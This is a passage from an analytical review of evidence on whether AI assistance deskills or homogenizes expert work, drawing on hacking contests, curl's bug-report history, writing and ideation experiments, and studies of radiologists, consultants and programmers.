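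This is good evidence that the AI took over much of the hands-on work and some of the thinking. Diluted craft also requires worse results than the players would have had without the AI, and the study had no unassisted control group to test this. Running a command quickly isn't always careless, since a command that only lists files needs little thought. A player who ignored a bad suggestion without telling the assistant would probably not have counted as rejecting it.

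Players who knew more about security also ran commands almost immediately, but they got more from the model because they told it more. One high-scoring team told it that a server seemed to be delaying its replies on purpose, while a lower-scoring team pasted in output with much less explanation. Working with an AI did not stop the high-scoring team from noticing the kind of small clue that red teamers might miss if AI assistance diluted their skills.

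On hard challenges, players with little security knowledge tended to get stuck on one failing approach. That resembles anchoring, but beginners get stuck without AI too. Some of the weakest teams repeatedly asked for a complete solution, which worked 13% of the time, compared with a 27% success rate for novices overall. They may have done this mainly on the challenges they found hardest, so the repetition might not have lowered their success rate.

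The closest evidence that AI makes skilled people perform worse comes from three players who knew security fairly well but had little experience with AI. Two of them solved at most one challenge. Tang and colleagues suggest that difficulty using the AI lowered such players' performance. But the sample is tiny, and these players might have solved just as few challenges without AI.

### The same challenges without a person

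Tang and colleagues also gave the contest's 17 challenges to four autonomous agents and ran each agent on the three models that the players could use. The best combination of agent and model solved 12 challenges and scored 4,900 points, which would have put it second among the human teams. It needed about four hours and $95 of computing. The same agent scored only 1,100 points with the weakest model.

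Most teams therefore scored lower than a good agent working alone, which suggests negative synergy for the teams that used the assistant. But the agents had up to three attempts at each challenge, and the best ones could install tools and run commands themselves. The difference could come from the software around the model as much as from the people. Some of the human teams may also have made little use of AI.

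Human guidance could still improve the best agent's results. Its developers returned to the five challenges it had failed, gave it occasional guidance and solved two more, which raised its score to 5,700, higher than any human team's. In one case, the agent had kept trying to launch a program that needed a display on a machine without one, so a person told it to study the program's code instead.

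The extra 800 points are an uncertain measure of synergy, because the developers had already seen where the agent failed, and the agent got another attempt at each of those challenges. Without a second round of unguided attempts for comparison, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the guidance.

### NeuroGrid and the shrinking advantage

Hack The Box ran a much larger contest, NeuroGrid, over 72 hours in November 2025. 120 AI-assisted teams and 958 human-only teams each attempted at least one of its 36 challenges. The company published the results in *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, a briefing for security executives. Hack The Box has a commercial interest in the conclusions, because it sells cybersecurity training and the briefing recommends training staff to work with AI. The briefing describes the contest as a controlled comparison, although teams chose whether to enter with AI.

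| Teams compared | AI-assisted teams' solve rate, relative to human-only teams |
|---|---|
| All teams | 3.2 times |
| Top 25% | 2.84 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times |

Even in the top 5%, the AI-assisted teams solved more challenges than the human-only teams. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI-assisted team solved 32, but that gap between two teams is not enough to conclude that AI holds the best people back.

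A smaller ratio can also go with a larger gain. Suppose weak teams solve 10% of the challenges without AI and 32% with it, a ratio of 3.2 and a gain of 22 percentage points. If strong teams solve 50% without AI and 84.5% with it, their ratio is only 1.69, but their gain is 34.5 points. A group that solves 60% without AI could not reach a ratio of 1.69 even if it solved every challenge with AI.

Hack The Box's overall ratio is harder to interpret because the company calculated a ratio for each challenge and then averaged the ratios. Suppose 1% of human-only teams and 6% of AI-assisted teams solve one challenge, and half of each group solves another. The ratios are 6 and 1, so the average is 3.5, although the AI-assisted teams solve only about 10% more in total. Very high ratios are less likely among top teams, because there are few challenges that almost none of them solve.

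The company also grouped teams by final rank rather than by skill, so a team could reach the top 5% because it had a very good agent. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025) describes an agent that finished fifth while its owner solved nothing by hand. The owner started the agent, monitored it and encouraged it to try something else when it gave up. That is much closer to the model-only condition than to an expert working with an assistant. NeuroGrid therefore provides little evidence about how AI assistance affects experts, and we don't know how the winning human team would have done with AI.

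Reports conflict on whether AI-assisted teams were faster than human-only teams. Hack The Box's briefing reports that AI-assisted teams were 43% ahead across all teams that solved challenges, and about four times as fast in the top 5%. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that AI-assisted teams were marginally slower on average. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that lower-performing AI-assisted teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams and often got stuck in unproductive loops.

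That 12.5% is the clearest sign of harm in the contest, but it concerns weak teams. It could also be misleading, because solving times include only teams that solved the challenge. If AI enables a weak team to solve a challenge in the sixtieth hour, the AI-assisted group looks slower, while a similar human-only team that gives up doesn't affect its group's time.

### What happened to curl

A computer can instantly check a flag in a hacking contest, but when somebody reports a bug in real software, another person usually has to work out whether the report is right. The best-documented example of AI's effect on the people who check reports is curl, a free program and software library for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated thirty billion installations. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has written for years about the reports it receives.

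The project began paying for reports of genuine vulnerabilities in 2019. By July 2025, it had paid over $90,000 for 81 confirmed vulnerabilities, but the quality of reports had fallen. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) estimated that only about 5% of that year's submissions were genuine vulnerabilities, while about 20% were "AI slop", worthless reports written with AI. Three or four people each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report. At those rates, the team would spend 30 to 240 hours for each genuine vulnerability.

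The other three-quarters of submissions were neither genuine vulnerabilities nor obvious AI slop. Stenberg often suspected that AI had contributed to bad reports that looked human-written, but he couldn't be sure. So we can't tell from the figures how much of the wasted time was due to AI.

The maintainers tried several remedies before ending the bounty, according to LWN, a news site that covered a talk by Stenberg. They asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports, people stopped admitting it. Banning users didn't work well because they could open new accounts. Public shaming helped a little. At the end of January 2026, the project stopped paying for reports. It also moved reporting from the platform HackerOne to GitHub, but returned to HackerOne in March, still without payment.

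The reports then became much better. By April, Stenberg no longer considered slop a problem (*High-Quality Chaos*, 2026). Almost every report involved AI, and the team was confirming 15–16% of reports as vulnerabilities, about the same share as in 2024 or slightly more. Reports were also arriving about twice as fast as in 2025.

Ending the bounty may have discouraged careless reporters, but AI tools were improving too. Maintainers of other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they had seen the same trend. Curl's decision can hardly explain the trend in those projects.

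The improvement has lasted. In posts from October and November 2026, including *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg describes slop as practically gone since the spring, even though all of the hundreds of recent reports involved AI. By November, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, as many as the bounty had produced in its first six years.

### Good reports can be a burden too

The maintainers now have more work than they did when the reports were bad. By May 2026, they were receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. In one 24-hour period that month they received 18, as many as in two months two years earlier, according to Stenberg's weekly letter of May 18, 2026. The project refused all vulnerability reports in July so that its maintainers could rest. Since October 26, it has handled low- and medium-severity reports in public, partly so that more people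 can help.

Stenberg still finds AI-written reports far too long and too quick to call a bug a vulnerability. In November, Anthropic's automated OSS Scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three more weren't bugs at all, and the last was so wrong that following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described. As in the penetration-testing trial by Yu and colleagues, a rejected finding was not necessarily a false one. (The curl team had also recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability.)

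A tester's own score would not include the time that maintainers spend on correct but trivial reports.

### Careless reporters and skilled ones

The flood of bad reports in 2025 is weak evidence that AI made skilled people worse. Most people who report bugs to curl have never contacted the project before, and the maintainers usually know nothing about their experience. AI also made it easy for people with little knowledge to submit something that looked like a security report.

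An influx of unskilled newcomers can lower the average quality of reports even while every skilled reporter improves. Suppose three of every ten reports from skilled people are genuine, and AI raises that to five. If skilled people submit ten reports and newcomers use the same AI to submit 90 worthless ones, the share of genuine reports falls from 30% to 5%.

Something like this seems to have happened at curl. Stenberg's weekly letter of December 13, 2025 mentions two pieces of obvious AI slop that week, but people had also used AI-powered tools to find all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication. Around the time the bounty ended, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes, according to news coverage quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

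In September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic used OSS Scanner to find one of curl's worst flaws in a long time. The flaw could, in some circumstances, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. Stenberg praised the report, which included everything needed to reproduce the flaw. The same scanner later produced the 45 mostly trivial claims, so the tool alone doesn't determine how useful a report is.

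Stenberg advises reporters to begin with a short explanation in their own words, however much AI they have used. He argues that anyone who can't write one doesn't yet understand the flaw well enough to report it. This is a simple check on whether AI has weakened a reporter's skill, although someone could understand a flaw and still misjudge how much it matters.

### When people choose whether to use AI

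Curl's records don't show how any one reporter would have done without AI, and contest results don't show this for teams either. In Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, 17 of the top 25 teams had at least one AI agent, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. The agents may have helped those teams reach the top 25, or the best teams may have been quicker to adopt them.

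This kind of self-selection can even hide a loss. Suppose strong teams would solve 30 challenges without AI and 28 with it, while weak teams would solve 10 either way. If all the strong teams use AI and none of the weak ones do, the AI users average 28 challenges and the others 10. AI appears to add 18 challenges when it lowered each strong team's total by two. If people turn to AI mainly when they are stuck, the comparison can instead make AI look less helpful than it is.

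Comparing different years avoids some of this problem but introduces others. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) analysed six years of results from picoCTF, a large educational contest run by Carnegie Mellon University. Before AI tools were widely available, 84% of returning players improved their percentile rank in their second contest, compared with 41% of those whose second contest came after 2023.

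That could be a sign of deskilling, if players relied on AI instead of learning, but a percentile rank also depends on how everyone else performs. Nearly half of active first-time players solved at least one hard challenge in 2026, compared with 20–26% in most earlier years, so returning players could have improved a great deal and still dropped in rank. The second group of returning players may also have been less specialized. Kearns and colleagues consider AI the most plausible main cause of the changes in the contest, but they couldn't observe who used it.

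The 2026 results are even less informative about the best players, because the top 50 teams all solved every challenge. If AI had made some of them worse at solving unusual problems, their scores could not have shown it. An organizer could learn more by offering an agent to a random half of the teams that want one and including some challenges that even the best teams are unlikely to solve.

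## Experiments in writing and idea generation

Unlike contest organizers, writing researchers often assign AI help at random. They have also measured homogenization more directly than security researchers have, by asking many people to write on the same topic, with or without a model, and comparing the results.

### How to measure sameness

One method uses an *embedding model*, a program that turns each text into a list of numbers called a vector. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. *Cosine similarity* compares two vectors and is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, score each text *d* by its average similarity to every other text in a set of *n* texts on the same topic:

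hom(*d*) = (sum of the similarities between *d* and each other text) / (*n* − 1)

The average of these scores describes the whole set. Padmakumar and He also measure the share of ideas that are distinct. They list the main points of each text, group the points that are nearly the same, and divide the number of groups by the number of points.

Real vectors contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the first number measures how much a story is about adventure and the second how much it is about family. Three people each write a story alone and another with AI help, and readers rate the stories from 1 to 7.

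| Writer | Vector alone | Ideas alone | Rating alone | Vector with AI | Ideas with AI | Rating with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | Shipwreck, pirates | 4 | (0.96, 0.28) | Shipwreck, grandmother's map | 5 |
| B | (0, 1) | Twins, wedding | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) | Twins, grandmother's map | 6 |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | Twins, storm | 6 | (0.8, 0.6) | Twins, grandmother's map | 7 |

These vectors all have length 1, so the similarity of two stories is the product of their first numbers plus the product of their second numbers. Without AI, the similarity of A and B is 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. The average similarity of the three pairs is 0.47 without AI and 0.90 with it. The share of distinct ideas falls from five out of six to three out of six. Every story has improved, but a reader of all three gets less variety.

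Both methods depend on the researchers' choices. In Padmakumar and He's experiment, the share of distinct points in unaided essays ranged from 98% to 54%, depending on how readily the researchers merged similar points. Embedding models also differ, so scores from different experiments aren't comparable. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) add in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* that paraphrasing a story can raise its measured diversity without changing the plot.

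### Better ideas, less variety

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. They randomly assigned each writer to receive no AI help, one optional story idea from GPT-4, or up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI.

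Writers who could get up to five ideas from an AI produced stories rated 8.1% more novel and 9.0% more useful (roughly, more publishable) than unaided stories. With access to one idea, the gains were 5.4% and 3.7%. But the assisted stories were also more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the others in its group rose by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 points with up to five. The scores of unaided stories spanned 8.1 points, so these increases were 11% and 9% of that range. The assisted stories also resembled the AI's ideas about 5% more than unaided stories did, which suggests some anchoring.

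Padmakumar and He hired 38 freelancers with experience in writing or copyediting. The freelancers wrote 300 essays of about 300 words on ten topics: 100 alone, 100 with GPT-3 and 100 with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further on human feedback. Writers using a model had to request at least five suggestions per essay but could reject them all.

The average similarity of the essays' main points was 0.154 without assistance and 0.166 with InstructGPT, an increase of about 8%. GPT-3 had no significant effect, although it contributed about as much text. Each set of five suggestions from InstructGPT was also more alike than those from GPT-3. The phrases people wrote themselves were no more repetitive with a model than without one. The increase in similarity therefore seems to have come mainly from text that writers accepted from the model, not from a change in their own writing.

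The most dramatic figures come from *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2025), which reanalysed earlier experiments that had randomly assigned people to creative tasks with or without ChatGPT. In one task, people invented a toy using a brick and a fan. According to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, 94% of the ideas from ChatGPT users overlapped with others in the group, while Penn Today reports that every idea from the unaided group was unique. The institute presents this task as a striking example, so the usual loss of diversity may be much smaller.

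### What happened to skilled people

Experts produced worse work with AI in one experiment, but in others they merely gained less than novices or took longer without improving.

Chen and Chan (2024), in *Large Language Model in Creative Work*, had experts and non-experts write advertisements, and measured quality by clicks on social media. Experts did worse when a model ghostwrote most of the text than when they worked without it. Non-experts improved when the model acted as a sounding board and commented on their own drafts. The researchers' text analysis suggests that the ghostwritten drafts anchored people.

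Letting a model write the first draft resembles goal-level delegation in red teaming, yet the penetration testers who delegated goals in the trial by Yu and colleagues scored far higher on average than those without AI. The quality of the model's output may explain the difference. An expert copywriter can do worse by starting from a draft weaker than their own, but the testers' agent often reached machines that unaided testers did not.

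Doshi and Hauser found that more creative writers gained less from AI ideas, but did not get worse. They measured creativity before the writing task by asking participants to list ten words as different as possible and calculating the distance between them. Access to five AI ideas raised novelty by 10.7% and usefulness by 11.5% among the least creative writers, but made little difference to either among the most creative. This word test doesn't measure professional skill, but *NarrativeLoom* (2026) reports a similar pattern by writing expertise. In its 50-person experiment, a tool with several AI personas improved experts' ratings of the stories, and novice writers benefited more from its structure.

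*The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* provides the most detailed evidence about professionals. The researchers recruited 120 working designers to create an advertisement for a farm product and randomly assigned them to use the image generator Midjourney V6.1 while developing ideas, while turning an idea into a finished design, during both stages, or during neither. Three design professionals rated the work on a seven-point scale.

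Using AI to develop ideas raised the novelty of the early designs by about 2.7 points and took 12 minutes longer. Part of that gain may reflect polish, because designers without AI were judged on preliminary sketches. Using AI only for the finished design did not significantly increase creativity and took almost 15 minutes longer. When the estimates for the two stages are added, the final designs were about 1.6 points more novel than unaided work, whether designers used AI only for ideas or in both stages. For designers who already had help with ideas, using AI to finish the design therefore took more time with no measurable benefit.

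An earlier experiment with 192 students found the same contrast. During the finishing stage, design students with AI spent 57% longer without a significant gain in creativity, while students from other fields produced more creative work in about the same time.

The researchers blame *expertise fixation*, the tendency to stick to a familiar method when a better one exists. In chess research, for example, most expert players chose a well-known five-move solution and overlooked a less familiar three-move one. Professional designers who used AI only for finishing made an average of 16.3 revisions, compared with 13.0 without AI. The researchers take this as a sign that AI disrupted the designers' usual methods, but the extra revisions could also mean that the AI's images needed more repair.

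Designers can also become fixated on an example they have seen. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024), an experiment with 60 people, those who used an image generator stuck more closely to an initial example and produced fewer ideas, with less variety and originality. By contrast, the professionals with Midjourney tried about twice as many ideas as those without it (3.7 vs. 1.9). The tasks and tools differed, and the researchers in the 60-person experiment suspect that the results depend on how people write prompts and respond to the images.

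None of these results on designers shows whether different professionals' finished work became more alike. The best evidence on this question is still Padmakumar and He's essay experiment, which measured how varied the hired writers' essays were but not how good they were.

### Newer models and two assistants

More recent experiments have used better models, but mainly with online volunteers rather than professionals. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, analysed essays by 247 people who wrote alone, with one model (GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6), or with both. When people used both, the models had different roles. For an argumentative essay, for example, one raised counterarguments while the other focused on logic and evidence.

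| Help | Change in quality (on a scale of 1 to 5) | Average similarity of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.735 |
| One assistant | +0.33 | 0.748 |
| Two assistants with different roles | +0.23 | 0.737 |

Using one assistant made people's ideas significantly more alike, while using two left them about as varied as unaided work. But the difference between one and two assistants could be due to chance (p = 0.065). Because the two assistants were different models and also had different roles, the effects of these two changes can't be separated. More people felt overwhelmed or confused with two assistants.

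*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) tested whether people would use AI in more varied ways if they had a reason to. In its experiments, 200 people wrote short stories and 400 wrote pitches for a camera, half of them with GPT-5 mini. Within each half, some people could earn a bonus for originality and the others for technical quality.

AI-assisted texts were significantly more alike than texts people wrote alone in 19 of 28 comparisons based on embeddings. This was after people's editing had undone much of the narrowing, as the AI's first full drafts were on average 43% more alike than the final texts on these measures. Among people with AI, the originality bonus made pitches more varied on six of seven embedding measures, though still less varied than pitches people wrote alone. The bonus's effect on stories could be due to chance. People with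 the bonus kept using the AI but copied less of its text, and the technical quality of their writing was somewhat lower.

Experience with AI did not seem to keep people's writing from becoming more similar. Those who copied more of the model's text reported more experience with AI writing tools, and their texts were more alike. An expert red teamer who uses a model every day might be more inclined to accept its suggestions, although liking a model's suggestions may also lead people to use it more.

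### Where the person comes in

The stage at which a person contributes may matter more than how much they contribute. Li and colleagues had people and AI agents pass stories along a chain in which one contributor planned, the next wrote, and later ones reviewed and revised. The experiment involved 333 people and used an old model, GPT-4 Turbo.

Readers rated stories from chains made up entirely of AI agents as more creative than those from all-human chains (5.10 compared with 4.35 out of 7). But the AI stories were much less varied, with a diversity score of 0.19 compared with 0.53. When a person wrote the plan and AI did the rest, variety rose and the stories remained as creative as the all-AI ones. When a person did the revising instead, variety also rose but creativity fell. Having a person write or review in the middle of the chain increased variety much less.

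*Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2024) supports keeping people involved early. The stories' similarity in genre rose from 0.53 to about 0.59 when people only confirmed the AI's work, but it did not rise significantly when they helped develop the ideas and outline.

Planning without AI first may not be enough, though. In Jo and Raghavan's story experiment, everyone had up to five minutes to brainstorm without AI, and the assisted stories still ended up more alike. The results may differ because the agents in the chain had to build on a person's plan, while people with a chatbot could set their own plan aside and ask for a complete draft. Of the people with AI, 91% asked for at least one complete draft.

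### Personas, prompts and several models

Another approach is to vary the model's suggestions. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment by using ten AI personas to generate 300 story plots. The researchers concluded that ideas may become less varied because everyone is given the same AI setup, rather than because of AI itself. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Meincke and Terwiesch also recommend varying prompts, starting with human ideas and using several models.

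Using several models may add less variety than their number suggests. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) compared stories from ten models with stories people had written from the same prompts, and the human stories were consistently less alike than the models' stories. In *IDEAFix* (2026), certain prompts made individual ideas more novel, but the solutions from different models remained similar. Team members who each use a different model may therefore still come up with many of the same ideas.

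AI can also increase variety in a group. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), people and AI agents wrote stories that built on earlier ones. Stories from the AI-only groups were the most varied at first but became less varied over time. Stories from the mixed groups started about as varied as those from the human-only groups and ended up the most varied. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that most experiments have covered only a few fixed combinations of tasks, AI agents and users, which may be why their results are hard to reconcile.

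### After people stop using AI

Two experiments suggest that some effects last after people stop using the model. In *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), 61 college students did creative tasks over seven days, and some of them used ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users did better for five days. They then worked without it on the seventh day and again about a month later. Their performance returned to its original level, but their ideas remained more alike than those of the other group.

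The students were no less creative than they had been at the start, so this isn't deskilling in the usual sense. Perhaps they had learned the model's habits. But the comparison group worked alone and saw no shared suggestions, so the experiment can't show whether suggestions from a single human teacher would have had the same lasting effect.

*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024), with 1,100 participants, offers stronger evidence of lower performance. People did better while they had a model's help, but those who had received guidance from a model later did worse on unaided tasks than people who had never had AI help. The unaided tasks came soon after the assisted ones, so the result doesn't show how professionals would be affected over months or years. Padmakumar and He found no change in the phrases people wrote themselves, but they looked only at writing done while the model was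 available.

### From stories to attacks

Variety can matter more in red teaming than in writing. A publisher can print one excellent story even if the other nine submissions resemble it, but a client whose penetration testers all try similar attacks may remain exposed to an unusual one that nobody tried. The team coverage formula describes this loss.

However, the similarity scores from writing experiments can't be used in that formula. Suppose each of the 45 pairs among ten reports has a similarity of 0.50. If two of the reports become identical and nothing else changes, the client loses coverage and the average rises to 0.51. The average rises by the same amount if all ten testers adopt slightly more similar wording but still find different weaknesses, and then the client loses no coverage.

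Text similarity is also a poor guide to how much attacks differ, because two nearly identical commands can expose separate flaws on two machines, and very different prompts can exploit the same weakness in a chatbot. Researchers who study red teams therefore need to count distinct weaknesses, even though this takes much more work than comparing texts.

Red teamers have an advantage over writers because they can often test an idea as soon as they have it. The copywriters presumably learned how many clicks an ad received only after finishing it. A red teamer who tries a model's suggested attack may find out within minutes that it fails, which should make a bad suggestion easier to abandon.

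But testing can also lead people to repeat whatever works, as Tava's automated attacker did. Ruth could quickly confirm that the freight company's tracking-number box accepts database commands without learning anything about a weakness that neither she nor the model had thought to look for.

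## Experiments with doctors, consultants, programmers and other analysts

Doctors, consultants and programmers are more like penetration testers than writers are, because their answers can be clearly wrong. Many participants in these experiments also had years of practice. The experiments produced several of the best-known findings that AI makes skilled people worse, but some of those findings depend on models that few professionals would still choose.

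### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into standard categories of suspicion. Beside each image was a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
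|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists did much better than the others, but they still misjudged more than half of the images. Wrong suggestions that exaggerated the danger also swayed them less than they swayed the inexperienced group.

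The abstract mentions no group that read the mammograms without suggestions, so we can't tell whether the suggestions made the radiologists better or worse than they would have been alone. If the percentages in the table apply to the last 40 mammograms, where 70% of the suggestions were right, the very experienced radiologists were correct roughly 71% of the time overall and the inexperienced ones roughly 62%. The suggestions made the very experienced radiologists worse only if they would have scored above that level alone. The inexperienced radiologists would have done better by copying every suggestion, which would have made them correct 70% of the time.

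The radiologists' results are good evidence that a wrong suggestion can mislead an expert who has the contrary evidence on the screen. They may have anchored on the suggestion, or they may have deferred to it without forming a view of their own. The suggestions didn't come from a real AI, so newer models don't make the result obsolete. Its relevance depends on how often the advice is wrong and whether the person can tell.

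The result with radiologists should carry over best to judgements that a tester can't quickly check, such as how serious a finding is or whether a part of the network is worth more time. When an agent calls a password-reset page exploitable, the tester can try to reset a password, whereas a radiologist reading a mammogram has no such test because they can't take a tissue sample. A run of correct leads at the start of a job might also make a tester less watchful later, but Dratsch and colleagues couldn't measure this effect because they gave every radiologist the same ten correct suggestions.

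### Research that raises confidence in a wrong answer

Checking an AI's answers doesn't always help. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied people who had to judge GPT-4's answers on subjects they didn't know well. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. The participants knew the model was usually right but sometimes wrong.

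In the first study, 192 people recruited online answered difficult questions with two possible answers. GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. Participants gave a probability for each answer, talked with the model and then gave new probabilities. Half the participants first read arguments that GPT-4 had written for both answers.

Reading both arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but it gave no overall advantage. A small loss on the other questions would cancel the gain. For example, if accuracy rose by nine percentage points on the quarter of questions that GPT-4 got wrong and fell by three points on the rest, the average would stay the same.

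In the second study, participants read long answers by GPT-4 and then researched its claims online. One group also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to do the research. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers, even when the answers were wrong. This resembles anchoring, because people could gather new evidence and still ended up further from the truth.

Ruth could have made the same mistake with the mail gateway, because reading about its published flaw would only have made her more confident in the lead. The finding should apply to testers who check a model's claims by reading about them, and much less to testers who check them by attacking the target.

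The participants also lacked expert knowledge, which may have mattered a great deal. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had beaten both the model alone and people alone. They concluded that these people probably succeeded partly because they knew things the model did not. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. People might have achieved some of the earlier result simply by giving their own answer when they knew it and accepting the model's when they didn't.

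If so, a tester's advantage lies in knowledge the model lacks, such as how a particular client names its servers. That advantage shrinks as models learn more. Both studies used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to catch. Recchia and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges agreed with stronger models more often and were less accurate as a result.

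### Consultants and a task designed to defeat GPT-4

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues looked for a task on which a model would mislead professionals. They randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in how to use it.

About half of the consultants worked through 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, such as inventing and marketing a new shoe. Those with the model completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% higher. Consultants who had scored below average on an earlier task improved by 43%, compared with 17% for those who had scored above average. Consultants with GPT-4 also produced less varied ideas, as in the writing experiments.

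The other consultants had to advise the head of an imaginary company on which of its brands to invest in. They received a spreadsheet of past results and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet seemed sufficient, but details in the interviews pointed to a different answer. A careful reader could find the right answer, but GPT-4 tended to get it wrong even with all the material.

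About 84% of the consultants without AI chose the right brand, compared with 60–70% of those with GPT-4. The average gap was 19 percentage points. Training in using the model did not prevent the drop in accuracy.

Some loss was almost inevitable, because the researchers had chosen a task that the model got wrong. A model that is always wrong cannot correct anyone's mistakes, so the break-even formula reduces accuracy with help to *p*(1 − *b*). If *p* is 0.84 and accuracy with help is 0.65, *b* is about 0.23. Assuming the model was always wrong, GPT-4 misled nearly a quarter of the consultants who would have been right without it. The experiment measures how badly a misleading model can hurt professionals on such a task, but not how often they face such tasks.

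Either anchoring or diluted craft could explain the loss. Some consultants may have read the interviews but still trusted GPT-4's conclusion. Others may have let GPT-4 read them instead and never seen the important details.

GPT-4 is now obsolete, and a current model might well notice what the interviews imply. But researchers could build a new version of the task for any model whose blind spots they know. For the result to apply to security testing, the obvious evidence would have to suggest the wrong answer, the model would have to rely on that evidence, and the tester would need to have no easy way to test the answer, just as the consultants could not test theirs by briefly investing in a brand.

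### Programmers who thought they were faster

The clearest experimental evidence that AI assistance harms experts concerns how long their work takes. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced programmers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

Each programmer listed real tasks from a large open-source project, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The researchers then simulated a coin toss to decide whether the programmer could use AI on each task. When they could use AI, programmers were free to choose any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

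Across 246 tasks, programmers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics had predicted a saving of 39%, and experts in machine learning had predicted 38%.

The programmers defined each task before they knew whether they could use AI, so the results couldn't improve just because AI users wrote more lines of code or split their work into smaller pieces. Each programmer worked both with and without AI, which removes differences in skill between the groups. But the study had only 16 programmers, they reported their own times, and only 44% had used Cursor before. The confidence interval for the increase in time runs from 2% to 39%, so the true slowdown could have been very small.

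This loss resembles the time lost to checking in the diluted-craft model, where a fast expert gives up productive time to deal with a model's output. It has little to do with anchoring or homogenization. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes and found evidence that five contributed, many of them specific to this setting. A programmer with five years on a project already knows much of what the model has to infer. The projects also had high standards, so working code might still have needed a lot of correction.

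An outside penetration tester usually lacks this advantage. Ruth had never seen the freight company's network before Monday, so she had no prior knowledge of it that the model lacked. The slowdown is more likely to affect an internal red team that has attacked the same company's systems for years, and then only if its AI tools are as weak as those of early 2025.

The programmers' mistaken belief is more relevant to red teaming in general. They were experts, had just done the work and still got the direction of the effect wrong. In the experiment by Basque and colleagues, many expert reverse engineers also praised features that had not measurably helped them. Asking a red team's members is therefore not a reliable way to find out whether AI saves them time.

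### The programmers who would not work without AI

Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools. It kept ten of the original programmers and recruited 47 more. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026) that the new data were unreliable evidence of AI's effect.

| Programmers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
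|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Later study, returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Later study, new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates suggest a speed-up, but neither rules out a slowdown. The larger problem was that programmers increasingly refused to work without AI, and some would not join the study. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined told the researchers they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20.

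Withholding tasks on which AI helps from an experiment makes AI look less useful than it is. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI makes no difference to five of them and cuts the other five to two hours each, so it reduces the average time from ten hours to six, a saving of 40%. If the programmer withholds four of the five tasks on which AI helps, the remaining six take an average of 8.7 hours with AI, and the measured saving is only 13%.

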